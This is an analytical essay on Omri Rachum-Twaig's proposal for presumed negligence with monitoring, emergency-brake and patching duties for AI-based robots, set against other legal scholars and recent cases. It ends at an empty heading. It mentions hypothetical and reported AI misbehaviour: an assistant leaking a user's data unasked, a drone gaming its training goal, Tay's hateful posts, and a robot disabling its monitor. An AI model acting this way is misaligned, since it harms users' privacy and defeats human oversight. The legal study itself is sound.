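# Omri Rachum-Twaig on liability for AI-based robots

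## Who Rachum-Twaig is and the problem he addresses

Omri Rachum-Twaig is an Israeli lawyer and scholar of law and technology. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), an article in the *University of Illinois Law Review*, he asks who should pay when a machine causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw. This is a question of tort law, which determines when someone must pay for harming another outside a contract. Rachum-Twaig thinks existing tort law is poorly suited to machines that learn their own behaviour. He wants courts to presume that the people who build or run such machines were careless unless they met three specific duties.

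In the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Interview with Omri Rachum-Twaig*, Rachum-Twaig says he went straight from a career as a performing musician to law school, which drew him to intellectual property and then to technology. He clerked at the Israeli Supreme Court, earned a doctorate in copyright law from Tel Aviv University in 2017, and teaches there as an adjunct professor. He is also a partner at the law firm FISCHER (FBC & Co.), where he advises companies on artificial intelligence, among other subjects, according to the firm's profile of him, *Omri Rachum-Twaig, Dr*.

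He wrote the robot article as a research fellow at the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Research Center, which funded the work together with the Israel National Cyber Directorate, a government agency. He told the interviewer that tort law matters to cyber security because robots will soon populate cyberspace, which will be less secure if the law cannot impose liability for what they do. His example was a digital assistant that sells its user's personal data because that is the most efficient way to finish some everyday task, although neither the user nor the designer told it to.

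### Two chatbots

The article opens with two real chatbot cases. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and the program adjusted what it wrote based on users' messages. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Rachum-Twaig says this behaviour surprised the company as much as anyone.

Tay's behaviour surprised Microsoft, but the company's post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) reads more like an admission of carelessness than a report of something unforeseeable. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, and it blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. It also conceded "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took full responsibility for not having seen the possibility in advance. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), the American law professors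 Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey class Tay as a case of misuse by third parties and see no reason to call its design defective, though they concede in a footnote that someone might call the failure to plan for a hijacking by Nazis a defect. One line in Microsoft's post does support Rachum-Twaig, because the company said it could not fully predict how people would misuse such systems without learning from mistakes.

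His account of the other case, Facebook's negotiating bots, needs correcting. Relying on a newspaper report from July 2017, he writes that two bots began to converse unintelligibly, that the developers could not decipher the code, and that Facebook therefore shut the project down. Facebook had described the experiment a month earlier. Two programs exchanged messages to agree on how to divide a set of objects, such as two books, a hat and three balls. Each was assigned its own values for the objects, hidden from the other, and both scored zero if they reached no deal after ten rounds. The researchers first trained a program to imitate human negotiators, then had it practise and rewarded it for good deals. When both programs in a pair were allowed to keep learning, their messages drifted away from English.

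The bots drifted from English because, in those runs, the researchers had rewarded them for the deal and not for the English. The result could still be deciphered. Fortune (2026) interprets the line "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. The researchers then held one program fixed and trained the other to produce humanlike language as well as good deals. Mike Lewis, one of the Facebook team, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there was no panic and that the project had not been shut down. The team had stopped some runs and changed the settings, he said, because it wanted bots that could talk to people. Lemley and Casey also use these bots as an example of unforeseen behaviour, but the report they cite debunks the panic.

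Rachum-Twaig acknowledges that neither bot did much damage. To connect them to tort law, he has to imagine a Tay influential enough to inspire hate groups that commit violence, or robots that conspire to take over Facebook accounts and extract financial data. The two cases are decent evidence that learning programs surprise their makers, but he has only hypothetical examples of injuries that no careful person could have anticipated, which are the subject of his argument.

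### What a claimant has to prove

His legal material is American, and most of it comes from the Restatements. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars, writes these to summarize the case law of the states as numbered rules. Courts often follow the Restatements but are not bound by them.

The default rule for accidents is negligence, which means liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. For breach, Rachum-Twaig uses the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 American ruling, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is in breach if

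B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution the defendant left out, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $300 sensor would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million injury. The expected loss is $1,000, so leaving the sensor out is negligent. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to $100 and a reasonable person may do without it. The sum is easy as long as somebody can put a figure on P and L.

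Foreseeability limits the whole inquiry, so a defendant is liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated, though generally only the type of harm must be foreseeable. A driver who runs a red light can be liable for a pedestrian's broken wrist without having foreseen that particular pedestrian or injury.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm regardless of how careful he or she was. The Restatement applies it to abnormally dangerous activities, and the standard example is blasting with explosives. The claimant still has to show that the activity caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the defendant was careless.

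Products liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings, mixes the two approaches. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Ryan Calo (2015) summarizes the usual rule that people injured by products they buy can generally recover without showing negligence, provided the seller is in the business of selling. That rule holds best for manufacturing defects, where a unit differed from its specification when it left the factory. For a bad design or a missing warning, the Restatement's test is whether a reasonable alternative design or a reasonable warning would have reduced a *foreseeable* risk. As Rachum-Twaig points out, the design test weighs costs and benefits much as the negligence test does, so foreseeability still matters even though the liability is called strict.

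All of these rules assume that somebody acted. Lawyers use the word "agency" for the capacity to act on purpose, which the law attributes to people and, by extension, to corporations. They also use it for the principal-agent relationship, in which an agent acts for a principal, who may be liable for what the agent does, as a restaurant may be liable for a waiter who scalds a customer. Rachum-Twaig needs both meanings. A robot has no legal capacity to act on purpose, so there is no point in suing it. A claimant has to find a person or company behind the robot to sue instead, and the principal-agent relationship is one possible basis for that claim.

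### What he means by a robot

Calo had defined robots as artificial objects or systems that sense the world, process what they sense and act on it. This excludes a laptop with a camera, which does not act on the world, and a remote-controlled car, because a person does the processing. Calo then picked out three qualities of robots that matter to lawyers: embodiment (they can physically hurt people), emergence (they behave in useful ways that nobody predicted) and social valence (people respond to them as if they were alive, and soldiers have taken risks to save military robots).

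Rachum-Twaig does not require a robot to have a physical body. He doubts that the line between physical and digital makes much difference to liability, and a disembodied program can raise the same problems. He follows Lemley and Casey, whose definition covers any hardware or software "exhibiting intelligent behavior", and splits it into the robot and the AI. The robot is the non-human agent, either a machine or a piece of software, that is capable of demonstrating AI. The AI is the program the robot runs on, which causes it to act in ways that humans inherently cannot foresee or cannot explain. This split lets him separate the robot's acts from those of the people who coded it, and it shifts the focus to the program. Of Calo's three qualities, he in substance keeps only emergence.

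He thinks such programs exist because of machine learning. In older AI, programmers wrote the rules by hand, so anyone could trace a decision back to an instruction, but exceptions were a problem. Lemley and Casey give the example of a program with the rule that every dog has four legs, which can't handle a dog that has lost one unless a programmer anticipated this. With machine learning, designers set a goal instead, and the program tries things, gets feedback and in effect writes its own instructions. The designers may then know that it reached the goal but not how.

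Lemley and Casey give an example of what can go wrong. Engineers were training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards the centre. It did well at first, but then began to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge. The engineers eventually worked out that they had switched the drone off and carried it back in each time it strayed outside, so the program had correctly learned that leaving was the best way to get back to the middle.

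Nobody foresaw that behaviour, but the engineers could explain it afterwards. Rachum-Twaig's definition still covers it, because the definition requires only that people be unable to foresee a system's behaviour or unable to explain it. He treats both as matters of degree. Behaviour is easier to predict when the goal is precise and the setting is predictable than when the goal is vague and the setting is full of people and other machines. Training on human-labelled examples tends to give more stable results than having a program sort unlabelled data, and he expects systems that keep learning new skills to be less stable still.

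Much of the argument rests on this definition, which is partly circular. If the makers of a system can foresee and explain what it will do, it is not an AI-based robot in his sense. It is therefore true by definition that the makers of an AI-based robot either cannot foresee or cannot explain what it will do. How many real systems fit the definition is a separate, empirical question.

Most of the legal writing on robots and liability in 2020 was about self-driving cars. Rachum-Twaig considers them unrepresentative, although he returned to them in a 2025 article. He argues that cars pursue very specific goals in an environment tightly constrained by physics and traffic law, so at least some of what they do can be predicted, or explained afterward. He suggests that this may be why he reaches different conclusions from scholars who start with cars. But Lemley and Casey use a busy city street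 as their example of an environment with too many uncertainties for hand-written rules, which conflicts with his claim that the environment is tightly constrained. His article gives a better reason for setting cars aside elsewhere, which is that a collision caused by running a red light is a foreseeable type of harm even if nobody can reconstruct why the car ran it.

He accepts that the definition may not describe the robots of 2020, or may describe only parts of the technology. He means it for future systems that fit it fully and for some situations that contemporary robots create. Where people supervise the AI closely, or where a case raises no problem of agency or foreseeability, he wants ordinary law to apply. If a robot that serves drinks in a diner injures a customer, the owner may well be liable as the robot's principal, and no new theory is needed.

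### The harms he expects

Product liability cases usually involve injury or property damage. Rachum-Twaig expects AI-based robots to cause a wider range of harms, because a product that makes choices and connects to other machines and people can do damage without breaking.

In his first example, which concerns privacy, a personal assistant that has information about its user's medical history, finances and private affairs discloses it to a third party without consent. He adds in a footnote that the assistant may believe the disclosure will help the user, and that it sends nothing to its manufacturer. He wants to distinguish this case from the familiar one in which a company wants the data and collects it through a device in the home.

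He also expects harm to personal autonomy. For example, a home-security robot might mistake a family member for a burglar and lock that person in. If a human guard did this, the victim might sue for false imprisonment, but that tort ordinarily requires someone who meant to confine the victim, and in the robot's case no human did. Rachum-Twaig also counts discrimination by a system that nobody designed to discriminate as a harm to autonomy, and cites the recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after it showed bias against women.

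Rachum-Twaig also expects robots to cause pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or property, because they will take part in people's financial affairs as they will in everything else. Courts are generally reluctant to award tort damages for such losses, and the products liability Restatement covers only harm to persons and property. It would not cover a user whose AI assistant emptied their savings account through a series of bad trades.

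## Why he argues that existing tort law falls short

The personal assistant that leaks its owner's secrets is the best of Rachum-Twaig's examples for testing his argument, because it raises problems under every doctrine he discusses. Suppose the assistant knows about its owner's illness and debts. While looking for a cheaper loan, it sends this information to a mortgage broker without being asked, and the broker's lender turns the owner down after seeing the file. The broker and the loan are additions to his example, made to give the owner a concrete loss.

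### Finding someone who acted

The owner cannot sue the assistant because a program is not a legal person, and Rachum-Twaig does not expect that to change soon. Some person or company has to be liable for what the assistant does, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does.

Under the Restatement of Agency, a principal-agent relationship begins when the principal shows that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and the agent understands this. Rachum-Twaig thinks a machine that understands instructions might qualify, since conduct can show assent just as words can. He is more concerned about control, because an employer is vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong without being at fault, only for employees. For this purpose, the Restatement counts an agent as an employee if the principal directs how the work is done or has the right to direct it. Rachum-Twaig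 doubts that anyone controls a program in this sense if nobody can predict or explain what it will do.

That definition favors the owner more than Rachum-Twaig allows. It requires only a right to control, and restaurants have that right over waiters even though they cannot predict everything a waiter will do. A company that can update the assistant, cut off its access to email or shut it down arguably has more control than a restaurant does. The identity of the principal is a better reason for doubt. Rachum-Twaig says that a user who operates a machine may be its principal, and that its designer probably is not. Here the user is also the victim, so under this doctrine the owner would be both plaintiff and defendant.

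Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks an AI always has a principal. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she defines the principal as whoever can most affect what the AI does through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a technology's life this will usually be the designer or manufacturer, and later more often the operator or owner. If there are several principals, each is liable for the whole loss. Employers are not normally liable for a frolic, in which an employee goes off on business of their own, but Lior argues that an AI cannot go on a frolic because people coded its purposes into it. This is hard to accept for a general-purpose assistant that does whatever its owner asks. A court could still adopt her rule as a matter of policy and hold a company that uses an AI liable for everything the AI does. She cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline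 argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline honour a discount that the chatbot had promised.

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* has limited relevance here, because the claims arise under anti-discrimination statutes rather than tort law, and the judge treated Workday, not its software, as the agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to it. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claims go forward as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case does help the assistant's owner in one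 respect, since the judge saw no reason to treat screening decisions differently just because software had made them.

### Whether the assistant is a defective product

Rachum-Twaig thinks manufacturing defects pose no new difficulty. If a robot has a faulty part, its maker is liable just as a toaster's maker would be. But this owner's assistant has no manufacturing defect, because it runs the same program as everyone else's and meets its specification.

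The owner would have to claim that the design or the warnings were defective, and for both claims the Restatement counts only foreseeable risks. Rachum-Twaig regards unexpected behaviour as part of the product, because people buy such an assistant for its ability to work out things that nobody programmed. To call the design defective for that reason, a court would have to treat unforeseeable risks as foreseeable and hold the seller liable for something the seller could not prevent. A seller also cannot warn customers about a specific behaviour it does not know about. Under an older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. He points out that this test could hurt the owner's case, because a court might say that people who buy an AI know it can behave unexpectedly and have accepted the risk.

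This argument fits his own example badly. A competent lawyer would argue that the assistant was defective because it lacked a confirmation step, not because it learns. Such a step is a hand-written rule in the software that sends messages, and without it the assistant sent medical and financial data to a new recipient without the owner's approval. Rachum-Twaig does consider ground rules of this kind, such as a rule against killing people, but he answers that enough rules to make *every* act foreseeable would defeat the purpose of machine learning. That is true, but preventing the harm in his example would take only one rule.

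His better objections are that the products liability Restatement covers only harm to persons and property, which does not include losing a loan, and that the assistant may not be a product. If the owner pays a monthly fee for a program running on a company's servers, the company can say that it provides a service, and products liability does not cover service providers that don't make or sell a product.

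A federal court in Florida has since ruled on a similar question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the app was software, not a tangible good, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. It also argued that the app's output was protected speech or, failing that, that the app was a service, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

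A missing confirmation step looks like a defect in the app, so the ruling would help the assistant's owner past the first obstacle, but it would not make a lost loan count as harm to person or property. The ruling's authority is also limited because Conway was deciding whether the case could continue, and at that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The parties settled in January 2026, after what KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) describes as mediation, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court will review the ruling in that case. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

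### Abnormally dangerous activities

If nobody knows what AI-based robots will do, a court might hold whoever uses them strictly liable, as it would someone who blasts with explosives. Rachum-Twaig finds the idea appealing but thinks the doctrine does not fit. The Restatement lists six factors for courts to weigh. The middle column gives his view of each, and the last column applies it to the assistant.

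| Factor | His view of AI-based robots | The leaking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Does not fit: he expects them to cause harm less often than products that people operate | Nobody has a reliable figure |
| Harm likely to be great | Does not fit: he expects the harm to be no greater | Serious for the owner, small next to an explosion |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Fits almost all of them | Fits in part: a confirmation step would stop many leaks |
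| Activity not in common use | Will not fit once AI is widespread | Does not fit: such assistants are common in 2026 |
| Activity unsuited to its location | Fits sometimes, as when a medical robot is a patient's only treatment and no human supervises it | Does not fit: a phone or home is where it belongs |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Does not fit: he expects the benefits to be far larger | Does not fit |

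According to the Restatement's commentary, courts will ordinarily need several factors to apply the doctrine. Rachum-Twaig concludes that it will apply only in special cases, such as the unsupervised medical robot. That seems right for the assistant. But he assumes that people can estimate the overall risk from AI-based robots well enough to call it lower than the risk from human-operated products, and he says almost the reverse when he discusses negligence.

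### Negligence when nobody knows the odds

Rachum-Twaig thinks the owner could easily show a duty of care, because he expects courts to hold that manufacturers, distributors, operators and even users of AI-based robots owe one to potential victims. He sees the difficulty in breach, where the Hand formula compares B, the cost of a precaution, with P × L, the expected loss.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a leak costs the owner $20,000 and the confirmation step would cost $2 per user per year in engineering and annoyance. The result depends on P, the yearly chance of a leak.

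- If P is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $20, and leaving out the step is negligent.
- If P is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 20 cents, and leaving it out is reasonable.

The company is in breach if P is above B ÷ L, which is 1 in 10,000. A company that could not tell before release whether P was above or below that figure could not have applied the formula. Rachum-Twaig adds that a court would later find it just as hard to determine what the company should have known. L is also uncertain if the harm is of a new kind. He also doubts that a precaution is always available to price. If the only one is to keep the assistant off the market, the dispute is about whether the product should exist rather than about its safety features. B is then the whole value of the assistant, say $300 a year to each user, and the company is in breach only if P is above 1.5 percent.

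Lior, who otherwise defends existing doctrine, agrees with much of this. She says the formula is extremely difficult, though not impossible, to apply to AI because there is no agreement on B, P or L. For now, she says, negligence is not the right way to measure liability for harm caused by AI.

Still, not knowing P matters less than both of them suggest. If P lies in the same invented range, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is between 20 cents and $20. Leaving out a 10-cent precaution is then negligent at any probability in that range, and leaving out a $50 one never is. The court needs a better estimate only for precautions that cost between 20 cents and $20. A claimant who can point to a cheap safeguard may therefore win without knowing the odds, as long as someone can put rough limits on them. Rachum-Twaig's problem remains when nobody can set such limits or when no cheap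 safeguard exists.

The last element is causation, which has two parts. The owner must show that the leak would not have happened without the company's conduct, which is easy if that conduct is releasing an assistant with no confirmation step. The owner must also show proximate cause, meaning that the harm is close enough to the careless conduct for liability to be fair. Rachum-Twaig argues that a robot's unforeseeable or inexplicable act could break the link between the human defendant and the victim. Whether it does depends largely on how courts define the risk. Cecil Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, cites a Connecticut ruling in which the test is whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. If the company was careless in leaving out a safeguard against leaks, and a leak followed, the link holds even if nobody can explain why the program selected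 that broker.

### Can people foresee the type of harm?

Most of these objections depend on foreseeability. Rachum-Twaig concedes that many harms by AI-based robots will be foreseeable, and that the law generally requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable. But when the technology reaches its peak, he expects even the type of harm to be unforeseeable in many cases, because a machine that learns may be able to cause almost any type of harm.

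Rachum-Twaig's definition cannot establish that AI-based robots cause unforeseeable types of harm. It covers programs whose acts people cannot foresee or explain, but an unforeseeable act can cause an ordinary harm. He also gives no example of a new type of harm. Courts knew about leaked secrets, false imprisonment, discrimination and lost savings long before machine learning. He foresaw the assistant's leak in print in 2020, so a company that releases such an assistant now would struggle to say that nobody could have imagined it.

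His stronger argument does not depend on a new type of harm. If a robot can cause almost any harm, a court that defines "type" broadly will find everything foreseeable, and foreseeability will stop limiting liability. If the court defines it narrowly, victims will get nothing. He says, rightly, that the choice between broad and narrow is partly a value judgment. In the assistant example, "sends these debts to this broker" is too narrow for anyone to have foreseen, and "does some harm" is too vague to be useful, but "discloses confidential data without permission" is specific enough for a designer to know what to guard against. Courts have long defined harm at about that level, and he does not show why they could not do so here.

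Lior wants courts to choose a high level of generality whenever an AI pursues goals other than those its makers gave it. She argues that AI companies know this happens and sell the technology anyway. She does not mention Rachum-Twaig, but her position is one of the two outcomes he warns about. She accepts it because the alternative would let companies escape liability by pointing to a problem they knew about.

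Daria Kim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, criticizes the terms used throughout the debate. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) does not cite Rachum-Twaig. It argues that words like "autonomous" and "unpredictable" obscure the control shared by the many people who choose the training data, the model and the setting in which it runs. Kim therefore prefers to say that AI mediates harm rather than causes it, and compares such harm to a brick falling on a pedestrian. Gravity, a flaw in the building and the pedestrian's choice of route all contribute, and a court still has to decide whose contribution counts.

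In the assistant's case, someone gave it access to email, someone decided it need not ask before sending, and the owner typed in the debts. Courts already have ways of handling a loss with several possible causes. Some courts hold a defendant fully liable if the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Others divide the damages by likelihood, so a defendant with a 30 percent chance of having caused a $20,000 loss pays $6,000. Kim thinks lawyers should try these methods before inventing new ones.

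That advice is useful on causation, but it does less to answer Rachum-Twaig's argument about foreseeability. Kim stresses that machine learning models are deterministic, so the same input under the same conditions gives the same output. But a deterministic program can still produce an output nobody expected the first time it receives a new input. Kim also points out that most applications in 2023 had narrow tasks, which is a weaker reply now that general-purpose agents book flights and write code.

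Of the three critics, only Abungu cites Rachum-Twaig, listing him in a footnote among several scholars who doubt that anyone can know which precautions against AI would be enough. Abungu replies that unpredictability is a design choice. Developers could build simpler models that people can follow, such as decision trees, but they choose opaque ones because those perform better. On this view, developers should not escape liability by pleading unpredictability that they chose.

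A decision tree cannot do what the assistant does, so for many products the choice is between an unpredictable assistant and no assistant. Rachum-Twaig makes the same observation about precautions. Abungu may be right that developers should pay for the risks they profit from, but that supports strict liability more than a finding that they were careless.

Abungu's remedy is narrower than the argument behind it. American judges decide whether a duty of care exists, and most state courts consider foreseeability when they do. Some, including New York's, look closely at the particular facts and can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. Abungu wants judges deciding whether a duty exists to treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable. For example, if a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moved a heart patient down the surgery list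 and the patient died as a result, the family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted that particular error. The developer could still argue before the jury that it had taken reasonable care, or that the harm was too remote.

The proposal would not help the assistant's owner, because Abungu limits it to personal injury and excludes purely economic loss. Rachum-Twaig also thinks duty is easy to establish and breach is hard to prove, while Abungu sees duty as the main obstacle and thinks juries can handle breach without any change in the law. Abungu has the better evidence on duty, a review by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi of case law from every American jurisdiction. On breach, Abungu points out that juries have long decided cases about complicated science. In those cases experts could usually estimate the risk, but Rachum-Twaig argues that for some AI systems no expert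 will be able to.

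## His proposal: presumed negligence with safe harbors

Before proposing his own rule, Rachum-Twaig considers three more general changes: strict liability, which makes someone pay regardless of how careful they were; leaving everything to negligence; and replacing lawsuits with insurance. He rejects all three, though his reasons for rejecting strict liability are hard to reconcile with the duties he later proposes.

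### Strict liability

Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff argued in 1972 that a loss should fall on whoever is best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. With ordinary products this is usually the manufacturer. Rachum-Twaig replies that with an AI-based robot there may be no such party. A hospital that runs a medical robot often knows more about the risks than the patient does, and parents who leave a general-purpose assistant to watch their children may know more than its maker. But he thinks that in many cases everyone is equally ignorant of what the program will do, and strict liability then has no advantage over other rules.

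The economist Steven Shavell gives a reason to doubt this. People who must pay for all the harm they cause have an incentive to find out how much they are likely to cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot maker expects to pay $5 million a year in claims, and that a $1 million testing program would show it how to cut the claims to $2 million. Under strict liability, the maker runs the tests because it saves $2 million overall, and no judge has to decide how much testing is reasonable. Rachum-Twaig answers that the information may be technologically impossible to get. In that case designers learn nothing from the threat of liability, and they may build fewer robots than society would want.

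Yet in proposing a monitoring duty, he assumes that designers can learn more. He writes that they may know no more than anyone else about how a robot will behave over its life, but in explaining the duty to patch, he says that if anyone can understand the risk, it is the designers. These statements can both be true if the first describes the day of release and the second a year later, when the designer has records from thousands of machines. But then the ignorance is temporary, and Shavell's argument applies. Rachum-Twaig partly concedes this, saying that monitoring may leave a designer or operator so much better informed than the victim that strict liability becomes appropriate. Calabresi and Hirschoff also asked who can act on such knowledge, and a homeowner cannot rewrite the robot's program.

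Ketan Ramakrishnan raises better objections to strict liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first is that general-purpose AI models benefit many people who never pay the developer, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may hold back abilities that would do more good than harm. The second is that strict liability may not deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, one with a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence it has one, because the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful. Both arguments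 favor a rule that rewards care, which is what Rachum-Twaig wants, although the one about bankruptcy matters little for a household robot.

### Negligence and no-fault insurance

The economic case for negligence is that it gives both sides a reason to be careful. The injurer escapes liability by taking reasonable care, and the victim, who then bears the loss, tries to avoid the accident too. This works only if courts can say what reasonable care is. Rachum-Twaig thinks they can't for many AI-based robots, so people won't know which precautions to take and trials will be more expensive. He still bases his proposal on negligence and tries to supply the missing standard.

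Insurance would avoid the dispute about foreseeability. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for certain robots. Producers would buy the insurance, a compensation fund would back it, and a register would link each robot to its fund. Producers who paid into the fund would get limited liability. Victims would receive money without proving that anyone was careless.

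Rachum-Twaig sees the attraction of no-fault schemes but worries that they weaken deterrence. He also thinks such a scheme must cover everyone, which is politically impossible when the maker may be American, the operator British and the user Japanese. Finally, he does not see who should pay the premiums or how anyone could set them. Drivers are both the main causes and the main victims of car accidents, so they roughly insure one another, whereas designers, operators and users of robots do not.

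The argument about borders also counts against his own proposal, because tort law differs from country to country and his three duties would face the same problem with American, British and Japanese parties. He supports the argument with a footnote saying that New Zealand and Israel have no land borders, but Israel does. The problem with premiums is more serious, but it should ease as claims accumulate, and monitoring would produce some of the data. He accepts that no-fault insurance could work for self-driving cars, and for medical robots in countries with compulsory or collective health coverage.

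In *Product Liability in the Age of Connected Devices and Artificial Intelligence*, an early summary of the project, Rachum-Twaig listed "various insurance-based solutions" alongside oversight, emergency back-doors and duties of instruction. He suggested that companies using such tools might be exempt from tort liability. In the article, he dropped insurance from the list, added patching, and replaced the exemption with partial protection.

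### The three duties

The proposal keeps ordinary negligence but sets part of the standard of care in advance. It covers designers and operators whether they sell the robot or provide it as a service, which closes the gap products liability leaves for services. Ordinary law still governs easy cases, such as the robot waiter in the diner.

**Monitoring.** The designer or operator must watch for behavior that is unusual for the robot. Rachum-Twaig borrows the method from network security, where software raises an alarm at unusual activity, which can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. Another AI could also study a particular robot and predict when it is about to do harm. He told the Hebrew University of Jerusalem that we can detect irregularities and react in time even if we cannot expect what will go wrong or when. The duty includes warning potential victims. The monitoring must not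 expose the personal data of people around the robot, and it should not block everything unexpected, because that would defeat the robot's purpose. The monitor may also need protection from the robot, since a capable agent might find a way to disable it.

Designers must build in an **emergency brake**, a way to shut the robot down or at least switch off its intelligence and leave a plain machine. Whoever is best placed at the time must use it, whether that is a user standing next to the robot or a company monitoring it remotely. Nobody is liable for leaving a robot running when stopping it would have been unreasonable, and a careless shutdown can itself be negligent, for example if it halts a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

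**Support and patching.** Designers must keep supporting their robots after sale, and recall or patch them when monitoring reveals a problem. In an ordinary recall for a bad design, every unit has the same fault, but robots that have kept learning in different homes may not, so the designer has to draw statistical conclusions from many machines or deal with them case by case.

If a defendant breaches one of these duties, the court presumes negligence, so the victim does not have to prove it. Products liability no longer applies to a defendant who meets them, and the victim must prove negligence in the usual way. Rachum-Twaig expects this to be easier than it is now, because the monitoring will have produced evidence. He also counts users as possible defendants, since what a robot learns from its user may lead it to harm a third party. He does not say what a user would have to do beyond stopping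 the robot.

### The robot that locks someone in

In Rachum-Twaig's example, a home-security robot mistakes a family member for a burglar. Suppose the family member is a visiting nephew who is stuck for six hours, and that one company both designed the robot and runs it.

If the company built no way to release the doors, it breached the duty to include an emergency brake. Once the nephew shows that the robot locked him in and that there was no release, the court presumes the company was negligent. He needs no expert to explain why the program misclassified him, and nobody has to estimate how likely the mistake was. He may also have a design-defect claim, because Rachum-Twaig says courts could treat a missing shutdown feature as a defect.

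If the company had a working alarm, a remote release and up-to-date software, the nephew loses his products liability claim and has to prove carelessness, so the logs become important evidence. If an alarm reached the company's staff within five minutes and nobody looked at it until the evening, he should win. If the staff called the police at once and kept the doors shut because they had good reason to fear a real intruder, he probably loses, however long he waited.

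A monitor that looks for unusual behavior may also miss the mistake, because locking the doors on a suspected burglar is what this robot is for. It may likewise miss the assistant leaking its owner's secrets by email if the assistant sends emails all day. Rachum-Twaig does not say whether a company meets the monitoring duty by installing a monitor that could not have caught the mistake.

The presumption also doesn't guarantee the nephew any money, because it settles only whether the company was careless. Ramakrishnan points out that American negligence law protects people against purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Six hours of fear without a physical injury may not qualify. This is a serious gap in a proposal meant for harms to privacy, autonomy and savings, and it needs to be filled. Ramakrishnan would do so by giving developers a duty to take care not to release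 systems that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. False imprisonment is an intentional tort, so the nephew would then have a claim.

### What he leaves unsettled

Defendants can usually rebut a legal presumption. Rachum-Twaig writes of presumed negligence, but he also writes that failing to meet the rules "would lead to liability", which suggests that no explanation could help. His wording leaves it unclear whether a company could avoid liability by showing that a regional power cut had shut down its monitor for an hour.

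He also doesn't say clearly whether the breach must have caused the harm. Suppose the company had its alarm and its release but was late with a patch for the garden camera. Read literally, the rule makes the company liable for the locked doors. Under ordinary negligence law, a court would ask whether the patch would have made any difference, and a workable version of the proposal needs the same test. But this brings back some of the difficulty he hoped to avoid, because a court would have to work out what the robot was doing to decide whether a better monitor would have prevented the harm.

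Someone has to write the standards. The early summary mentioned both statutory duties and self-regulation, and the article refers to "clear rules or best practices". If judges set the standards case by case, they must weigh the cost of a better monitor against the harm it would prevent, a calculation Rachum-Twaig says they often cannot do. If the industry sets them, companies decide what they must do to be protected. A regulator could set them, but he offers his plan as an alternative to proposals for new regulation.

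The article also contradicts itself on the burden of proof. In the introduction and the detailed account of the proposal, Rachum-Twaig writes that meeting the rules shifts the burden of proving negligence back to the plaintiff. In the conclusion, he writes that including an emergency shutdown may shift it back to the designer. This is probably a mistake, because it would defeat the purpose of a safe harbor.

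A harder problem is that he both rewards and penalizes monitoring. Monitoring helps protect a company from products liability, but he adds that it may give the company enough control over the robot to be vicariously liable, and enough knowledge to justify strict liability. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to learn as little as the rule allows. Ramakrishnan sees this danger in tort liability generally, because developers know the most about the risks and the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing. Ramakrishnan's suggestions include extra damages against developers who lose a case and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.

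### Rival rules

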